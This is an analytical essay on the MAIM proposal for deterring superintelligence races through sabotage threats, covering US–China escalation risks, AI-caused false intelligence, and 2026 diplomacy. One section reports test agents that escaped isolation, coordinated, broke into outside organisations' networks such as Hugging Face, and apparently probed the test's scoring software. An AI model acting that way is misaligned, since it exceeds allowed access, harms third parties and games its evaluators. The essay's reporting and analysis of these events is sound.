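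The probabilities can be multiplied even if the events influence one another, because Delaney states the second and third premises as conditional on the earlier ones. But these probabilities are hard to judge, because each must already account for China's and America's guesses about each other.

The 25% also answers a narrower question than Delaney's description suggests. His figures divide the possibilities into four:

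| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 30% |
| China expects it, but attacks do not cause a six-month delay | 28% |
| Attacks cause a six-month delay, and the United States does not back down | 17% |
| Attacks cause a six-month delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

Under the second premise's definition, American AI suffers a six-month delay in both of the last two rows. The chance of such a delay is therefore about 42%, and the chance that the United States also gives way is 25%.

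Neither figure accounts for successful deterrence. If Washington held back because it expected sabotage, China would have no reason to attack, and the case would be counted in the second row as a failure of MAIM. Delaney recognises that a government that thought attacks likely and expected to back down might do best not to race visibly, but he gives this no probability. He also suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack because it cannot compete in AI, but his estimate leaves Russia out.

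These omissions suggest that the chance of some slowdown is higher than 25%, but the figures are personal judgments. Lowering the probability of each premise by ten percentage points reduces the result to 15%, and raising each by ten increases it to 39%.

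## Would the threats cause the war they are meant to prevent?

By Delaney's figures, there is a 17% chance that Chinese attacks delay American AI and Washington still refuses to give way. A sabotage campaign could then become a war. The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr think MAIM would make such a war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja say the race for superintelligence creates the danger, which MAIM would limit.

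### How likely is an attack?

In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Mueller says that two things must happen before an AI race leads to war. The race must give leaders a reason to use force, such as fear or overconfidence, and deterrence must then fail, so that a leader decides an attack is worth the consequences. He thinks the most likely route is a preventive attack, which could range from subtle sabotage and assassination to missile strikes.

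China might see no reason to attack. Mueller suggests it could follow closely behind the Americans, let them make the discoveries and then put the technology to better use. In that case, sabotage would damage the research China hoped to copy.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the conditions that push states towards preventive war and applies them to AGI. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. MAIM is mostly about stopping a rival. If it failed and one state reached AGI first, that state would have another reason to attack, because its rival would have years of practice at sabotage.

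The risk depends heavily on what leaders believe. The newsletter Import AI quotes the RAND study as finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting lead for whoever gets it first. In exercises about the arrival of AGI described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought the first state to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though this would mean bypassing the US government's usual procedures.

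Officials who accept the case for MAIM would have to take those same beliefs seriously. That is a real drawback, but keeping officials ignorant of a danger is unlikely to protect them from it. A better remedy might be evidence that losing the race would not be fatal. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any state confidently destroy a well-protected nuclear arsenal. The defender can hide submarines, move launchers, use decoys or smuggle bombs, and the attacker could never test its plan under real conditions. A government that believed this would have much less reason to start a war over AI. Mueller warns that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not Fearon is right.

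### The fear of being second

In a passage Mazarr quotes, the RAND critics wrote that MAIM could produce "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because neither side would know when the other's project had become dangerous. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of mutual assured destruction by rewarding a state for going first.

Schelling described in 1960 how this can lead two sides to attack even though both would rather not. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two states with AI projects each get 0.50 if neither sabotages the other. A state that strikes first gets 0.45 and its victim gets 0.10. If both strike, each gets 0.20. This is a trust dilemma, since neither wants to strike a rival that will wait. But a state should wait only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will wait too, and a few alarming intelligence reports could push its confidence below that level.

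Reliable retaliation makes patience easier. If the victim could always hit back hard enough to cut the first striker's payoff to 0.20, a state would need to be only 25% sure that its rival would be patient. MAIM has some of this protection because both countries have nuclear weapons and large armies, but the protection is weaker when the attack is secret and the victim doesn't know whom to hit.

### Pressure to strike before a rival hardens its sites

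A government can also feel pressure to attack because it may soon lose the chance. For example, it might see a 30% chance that a rival's project is a bid for dominance, and an attack now might have a 70% chance of stopping the project. If the government waits, it will learn whether the project is dangerous and will need to attack only if it is. L is the loss if a bid for dominance succeeds, and c is the loss from attacking, including the risk of war.

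| Situation | Expected loss from attacking now | Expected loss from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The site stays exposed | 0.09L + c | 0.09L + 0.3c |
| The site is exposed now but will soon be underground | 0.09L + c | 0.24L + 0.3c |
| The site is already underground | 0.24L + c | 0.24L + 0.3c |

The last two rows assume that an attack on an underground site works only 20% of the time. Waiting is always better in the first and third rows. In the second, attacking now is better if c is less than about 21% of L.

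The dangerous period is therefore the one in which projects move from exposed to protected sites. This helps to reconcile two opposing recommendations. Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to leave their projects exposed, while Mazarr, and Frelinger and Mueller, want them to become more resilient. Either arrangement could be stable once in place. The United States and China are starting with exposed sites, which favours leaving them exposed. Building underground is slow, so the dangerous period could last for years.

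But companies also harden themselves against sabotage when they improve their ordinary cybersecurity. A rival might then see its opportunity shrink month by month with no construction site to point to, and an agreement about bunkers would not help.

### Attacks on home soil

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing. They think such a war is especially plausible if a state cannot convincingly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They also suggest that better surveillance could make covert sabotage infeasible. If that happened, a state determined to stop a project would have little left except physical force, most likely missiles.

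Mueller points out that a large missile strike would also be obvious to everyone, whereas cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations could stay secret, which weakens any threat to retaliate. Deterrence by punishment therefore gets stronger as attacks escalate. This makes a sudden missile attack less likely, but it also means that a state may try many small attacks first and decide whether to use missiles only after they have failed, when it fears its rival most.

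Even a small attack could hurt people who have nothing to do with superintelligence. Mueller's list of possible targets includes power stations, transmission lines, chip factories and the researchers themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building data centres far from cities to reduce the harm. This would protect people who live nearby, but not a hospital that keeps its patients' records in a data centre a thousand miles away. A government whose hospitals had stopped working might not care that the attacker was aiming at an AI model in the same building as the records.

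AI sites could come under attack in a war that began over something else. Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan, in which either side might threaten the other's AI industry to force concessions or weaken its economy. Sabotage tools a state had prepared to enforce MAIM would then be available for a different purpose.

### States with little AI of their own

The United States and China both have AI projects to lose, so each can respond to sabotage by sabotaging the other's projects. Russia has much less AI work to lose, so threatening its projects would hardly restrain it. A country that Russia sabotaged would have to threaten something else, such as Russian banks or power supply, which would widen the conflict at once.

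More potential attackers also make an attack more likely. If three states each had an independent 10% chance of sabotaging a leading project in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 27%. An understanding between Washington and Beijing would not change the third state's 10% chance.

Fearon's argument may apply most strongly to Russia. He writes that even an amazing defence industry would not give a state much ability to coerce North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. Russia has thousands of them. A Russian government that trusted its arsenal could let the others race to build advanced AI. If it didn't trust its arsenal, the best hope might be Hendrycks's suggestion of a multilateral project, which would give Moscow a share of benefits that it could lose.

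### Could a sabotage contest stay small?

In 1965 Glenn Snyder described what strategists now call the stability–instability paradox. If two nuclear powers are sure that neither will start a nuclear war, they may feel safer fighting smaller ones. Pakistan sent troops into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. India fought to drive them out but ordered its aircraft not to cross the line dividing Kashmir. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other's territory with missiles and drones for four days before agreeing to a ceasefire.

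These cases support both halves of the paradox. Nuclear weapons did not prevent the fighting, but the fighting stayed limited. Powell's model of limited war formalizes the same idea.

A sabotage contest over AI might stay limited for similar reasons. Sabotage need not kill anyone, governments can pretend not to have noticed it, and past cyberattacks have rarely led to war. Fearon adds that hacking could discourage larger wars, because each side may suspect that the other has broken into its military networks and so doubt that a complicated operation would work.

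The number of attacks matters as well as their size. If a state carried out 40 acts of sabotage a year and each had a 0.5% chance of starting a war, the chance of war that year would be about 18%. A single missile strike with a 10% chance of starting one would be less dangerous. Because small attacks feel safe, a state may carry out so many that their total risk is larger than that of one large attack.

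India and Pakistan could stop fighting without either losing anything vital, but under MAIM the attacker believes its survival depends on stopping the project. It therefore cannot settle for attacks that fail, and the victim may believe its own survival depends on finishing. Sabotage mild enough to stay limited would probably be too weak to stop a state determined to build superintelligence.

### The Chinese ship

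In September 2026 CNN reported that the American military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The report circulated in the spring, during the war with Iran, and placed components of a nuclear weapons programme on the ship (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives more of CNN's account. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, the kind commanders are used to trusting. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials checked the report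 more closely and found the mistake.

All of this comes from four anonymous sources who spoke to one broadcaster, CNN. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific, where the original intelligence came from, responded to CNN. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One of its sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

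The second of those remarks is a guess. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and China protested but did not fight. An armed boarding at sea in 2026 would have been more dangerous, since China is now much stronger and sailors might have shot at one another. But *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle 2026) goes too far in suggesting that the incident could have led to human extinction, because both governments would have had to make several more bad decisions first.

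The *Yinhe* also shows that analysts could make this mistake without AI, but AI may make such mistakes more common and harder to spot. One of CNN's sources said the error was not an isolated case in the intelligence agencies, according to Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* adds that the US government has no single standard for checking what these tools produce.

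The analyst's task would be harder under MAIM, because a boarding party can open a container but nobody can walk into a foreign data centre to see whether people are still supervising the research. People caught the mistake about the ship partly because a boarding takes time to prepare. If a government had already hidden malicious code in a rival's project, an official could set it off within minutes of reading a false report.

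Rivals may also create false evidence on purpose. Admiral Frank Bradley, head of Special Operations Command, warned in August that simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (2026). The analyst who reportedly wrote the false report worked for his command.

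### AI agents that broke in without orders

Accidents can also come from AI systems that act on other people's computers. According to Biddle, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their software had broken into outside organisations' networks during internal tests. He compares this to a guided missile that veers off course after people launch it.

The best-documented case happened between 11 and 13 July, when AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring software worked.

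Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) describes similar break-ins during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly. An OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government website in June. The Straits Times' *What if an AI system started a war that no one wanted?* (2026) notes that the news broke during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September.

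In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had set its agents a hacking task but had not told them to attack that company. Nothing in METR's account suggests a political aim. The incidents are evidence that an AI company can attack someone by accident. Hugging Face and the Australian government were unlikely to suspect an act of war by the United States, but an accidental attack on a rival state would be enough to cause an international problem.

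Mueller's essay offers some reassurance. He finds strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, because a government always has to decide to fight. An intrusion by an AI agent would not be a war, but it could give a government a false reason to start one.

### How could a rival tell an accident from sabotage?

Finding out who was responsible for an attack by AI agents would probably take weeks, and the victim would need help from the country it suspected. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, that its agents were probably responsible. METR's findings came out on 26 August. The investigators knew what the agents had written to one another, which a Chinese ministry investigating a similar attack from outside would not know.

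The victim would have some clues, since an accidental intruder is more likely to come straight from a company's own servers, make no effort to hide, and take things no government would want. But a state could produce the same clues by using a commercial AI agent for its sabotage, then call the result an accident. In *防止一场人工智能世界大战*, an opinion article in a Singaporean newspaper, 杨 and 张 warn that this ambiguity could provoke retaliation or give cover to deliberate attackers.

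Quickly admitting to an accident would help, but perhaps not enough. If an agent from an American company corrupted files at a Chinese AI project, the company might say it was an accident. Companies might say this after 90% of real accidents and, as a cover story, after 30% of deliberate attacks. If Beijing had thought the two explanations were equally likely, the admission would lower its estimate of the chance of sabotage from 50% to 25%. If it had been 80% sure of sabotage, its estimate would still be 57%.

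A government has more reason to start with an 80% estimate that a failure was sabotage if its rival has publicly adopted a policy of sabotaging AI projects. MAIM therefore makes genuine accidents look more like sabotage. An open policy might help if a state admitted every act of sabotage, since its rival could then treat other failures as accidents. But the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are covert, so the rival could not trust a denial.

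Some people expect leaders to be careful. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* quotes a well-known person in AI policy who said that if the power grid failed and the cause might be China or a rogue AI, "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion". Another person thought that retaliation is usually limited and does not escalate. Nonzero objects that both assume a judicious president. That is a fair objection, though the officials who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship did act judiciously.

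Yang and Zhang point to a precedent for handling the problem. In 2015 President Obama and President Xi agreed that neither government would hack to steal business secrets for commercial gain, and that they would exchange information and help with each other's investigations. Security companies then recorded far fewer attacks by groups in China, although analysts noted that the decline had begun before the agreement. The two governments could use the AI incident channel that Washington announced in September to explain incidents to each other in a similar way. The channel would be less useful if either government were also running secret sabotage, because that government would have a reason to lie on it.

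### Does the proposal add to the danger?

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race could lead to preventive war even without MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues begin their paper by warning that AI could upset the balance of power and make a great-power war more likely, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who did not propose MAIM, reach the same conclusion about racing. But each of MAIM's measures affects this danger, increasing it in some ways and reducing it in others.

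| Measure | How it could prevent war | How it could cause war |
|---|---|---|
| Better cyber sabotage | States have less need for missiles | Hidden code looks like preparation for an attack, and accidents look deliberate |
| An announced escalation ladder | A victim is less likely to mistake a small attack for the start of a war | A state that has announced its next step loses face if it doesn't take it |
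| No hardening | Neither side has to strike before the other's sites are protected | Third states find the sites easy to attack too |
| Remote data centres | Attacks kill fewer people | Attacks cost less, so states may use them sooner |
| Inspections | Governments act on fewer false alarms | Inspectors learn how to damage the site |

Whether MAIM raises or lowers the risk of war depends on how much sabotage there would be without it. Suppose each side's preparations make sabotage more common, but clear rules cut its chance of leading to war from 10% to 4%. If sabotage was already 60% likely and rises to 80%, the chance of war falls from 6% to 3.2%. If it was only 10% likely and rises to 40%, the chance of war rises from 1% to 1.6%. Hendrycks and Khoja expect "unstructured preemption" by default, which matches the first case. If the RAND study is right that preventive attacks are unlikely,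 the second case is closer to the truth.

Supporters could object that a believable threat would make sabotage rarer by stopping states from racing. That would improve both results, but only if the threat worked, and the last section gave reasons to doubt that it would work on a state that badly wanted to win.

MAIM's most plausible benefit is delay, but whether delay would help is also disputed. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when nobody knows how far a rival has got, and that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage argues in the same collection that speed is the danger because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. MAIM would ease the pressure to rush, but it would also lengthen the period that worries Kreps. If it slowed AI without making AI easier to inspect,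 the two countries could spend the extra years watching each other with their sabotage tools ready.

Governments could adopt inspections, remote data centres and quick explanations of accidents without threatening sabotage. MAIM's supporters doubt that either side would accept inspections without some pressure. If they are right, limits on chip sales could supply that pressure with less risk of war than hiding code in a rival's data centre.

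## How are Washington and Beijing acting now?

In the autumn of 2026 the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI accidents, and Washington tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips. Very little of this resembles MAIM, since the commitments the two governments announced include no red line for AI research, no inspections and no escalation ladder.

### The September agreement

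On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. American officials proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents that affect national security. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week, and he and Trump accepted the idea. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for AI-related incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

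The White House calls the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that Trump dislikes the term "AI" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. The American name therefore does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the sense used in MAIM.

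Trade officials lead the dialogue on AI. China's Commerce Ministry counted the New York talks as the first round and placed them under the existing trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The dialogue started quickly because Bessent and He Lifeng already had regular talks. But in China, the Foreign Ministry's arms control department handles military AI alongside nuclear weapons and missiles, and in the United States, several agencies share responsibility for military AI. A warning about an AI agent inside a nuclear command network would need to reach the officials in those agencies quickly.

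### What would count as an incident?

Experts disagree about when a warning channel should be used. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's standard but might not be serious enough to meet Chan's.

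Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise a government might have nothing to pass on until the victim complained.

玉渊谭天, in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives a Chinese view of what the November round should settle. The account, whose name is Yuyuan Tantian in English, belongs to China's state broadcaster and cited people close to the Chinese negotiators. It listed three subjects:

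- what counts as a major risk, and which behaviour by an AI model means that people have seriously lost control of it;
- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if it stays silent;
- how to bring more countries into the discussion.

The second subject is the most ambitious, because a consequence for silence would turn a courtesy into an obligation.

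Even a precise rule of this kind would probably miss the event that MAIM is about. An intelligence recursion that went to plan would not break into any system or, at first, harm anyone, so neither Triolo's test nor Chan's would require Washington to disclose it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would include unexpected behaviour during AI research, which comes closer, but a rival that fears subordination is worried about a project that works as its owners intended.

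Bessent said in a November speech that he also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), written for the Chinese publisher Caixin, likewise proposes that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such talks could reveal more about frontier projects than an accident report would.

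Washington and Beijing set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. The report was published before that date, so it is evidence only that the round was planned.

### Human control of attacks

Sisson published more detailed proposals with Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai shortly before the September summit. Both had taken part in a dialogue on AI and national security that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes the proposals and reports that neither government had publicly endorsed them.

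Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wants to protect energy, finance and healthcare, and wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two governments cannot use the same words for very different practices.

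Sisson's rule governs who gives the order, so an official could still order the sabotage of an AI project. Jiang's protection for energy could restrict MAIM more, because cutting the power is one way to disable a data centre.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack. A call could establish that nobody had ordered it. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about the balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University says that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. Sisson and Jiang worry about decisions that leaders would have to make in minutes, and their hotline would help with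 those only if junior officers on both sides had permission to answer it.

Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Biden and Xi made a narrower agreement in 2024, covering decisions to use nuclear weapons.

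The new understanding rests largely on Bessent's word. No written statement released after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Volny's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that China's own account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but set no limits on military systems. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

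If both sides honoured the understanding, they would give up automatic retaliation, the AI-age version of throwing away the steering wheel in Chicken. But the understanding might not cover the attacks that matter most to MAIM, because either government could argue that quietly corrupting a training run is not a major military operation.

### Why the talks are not arms control

In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026), Erica Lonergan argues that the talks would not restrain AI development in either country or change the balance of AI power between them, and that they include no means of verification or enforcement. She therefore classes them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps of the kind Cold War rivals took to reduce secrecy and avoid accidental escalation.

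Her classification explains why the two governments could agree so quickly. Each can report an accident without slowing its research. An understanding about an intelligence recursion would require both sides to give up far more, and neither could easily check that the other was keeping it.

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) use two Soviet missiles to illustrate how hard it is to check compliance with arms control. A 1987 treaty banned the SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, and the two looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz say there is no comparable way to detect a dangerous outcome from an AI system before it happens.

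Employees of a US government laboratory, writing in their own names, call MAIM a prominent example of military AI arms control. That label is generous, because they define arms control as diplomatic limits on dangerous military AI, whereas MAIM's proponents say the threat of sabotage can work without a treaty. The label does fit the inspections that those proponents hope to win through the threat. Chan thinks any arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

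Beijing would have its own objections to a red line that rivals enforced by sabotage. Chinese officials argue that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, and Beijing sees many American technology controls as attempts to preserve American dominance. It could easily see a threat to disrupt Chinese AI research once it reached a certain stage in the same way.

### Deterring sabotage instead of threatening it

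American advice on security mostly conflicts with MAIM. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for military and intelligence data centres that could resist attack by the most capable states, whereas "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, recommends that both sides leave their projects exposed to sabotage.

Many specialists would go further than the Action Plan. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026), a paper from RAND and the security company Irregular, drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society. Fourteen of them scored possible measures in a workshop and rated a "national AI deterrence strategy" the most important, meaning clear government policies to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets.

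The ranking suggests that these experts did not think the United States had such a strategy yet. It is weaker evidence about what the government should do first, because the deterrence strategy was missing from the paper's other list, of the ten most cost-effective measures, which took account of how hard each measure would be and how much others were already doing. The paper discloses that Irregular sells security services to AI companies, although the government, not Irregular, would carry out a strategy to deter foreign spies.

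An American promise to punish sabotage would make the contest more like chicken if Beijing had also committed itself to sabotaging any bid for dominance.

In March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Amazon reported that drones had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, and some customers lost cloud services. The strikes were part of a regional war that had begun for other reasons, so they are poor evidence that states will attack one another's superintelligence projects. They do support the warning that an attack on a data centre also hurts the customers who rent space in it.

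### Chips and minerals

The United States already slows Chinese AI openly, without sabotaging Chinese data centres. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Three days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said that their agreement on human control had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

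Chip controls, like sabotage, have the immediate purpose of slowing a rival down, and they share a weakness with constant hacking as a deterrent. If Washington tightens them regardless of what Chinese companies do, Beijing gains nothing by avoiding an intelligence recursion. Washington could use the controls as a bargaining tool by offering to relax them in return for inspections, but it kept them out of the September talks.

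China's controls on minerals look more like a conditional threat. Beijing has suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which needs them for semiconductors and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that in November Beijing extended the suspension until 27 January 2027. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January. On 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20% tariff on China, and Beijing said it reserved the right to respond.

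This dispute has the payoffs of chicken, since both economies would suffer if the truce collapsed and each government would like the other to make the last concession. But the threats are public and reversible, and the two sides have been able to postpone the deadline, which drivers heading towards each other cannot do. The dispute is over tariffs and supplies, and neither side is demanding that the other stop an AI project in exchange for concessions.

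### Which game does the conduct fit?

| Conduct in 2026 | Closest description | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls and the effort to keep a lead | Ordinary competition | Washington pursues them whether or not China moves towards a recursion |
| Mineral bans and tariffs | Chicken, over trade | Both lose if the truce ends, and each wants the other to concede |
| Trump's vows not to slow AI | Partly chicken | They sound like a commitment, but he could drop them cheaply |
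| Incident channel and human control | Neither | Both governments fear the same accident, whoever is ahead |
| Drone strikes in the Gulf | Neither | They were part of a war over other matters |

The incident channel is closest to a trust dilemma, which threats would not help much to solve. Each government has reason to report its accidents if the other does the same, and reason to keep quiet if it expects to give away secrets and get nothing back. Triolo similarly says that whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

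None of this conduct tests MAIM's central prediction. No American company had reported crossing the proposal's red line, so a rival had no reason yet to carry out its threat. Washington and Beijing could have acted this way whether they feared sabotage or had never considered it. Their conduct is better evidence of whether they are following MAIM's recommendations. States that believed the proposal would be discussing red lines and the location of data centres, but the published terms of the talks cover neither.
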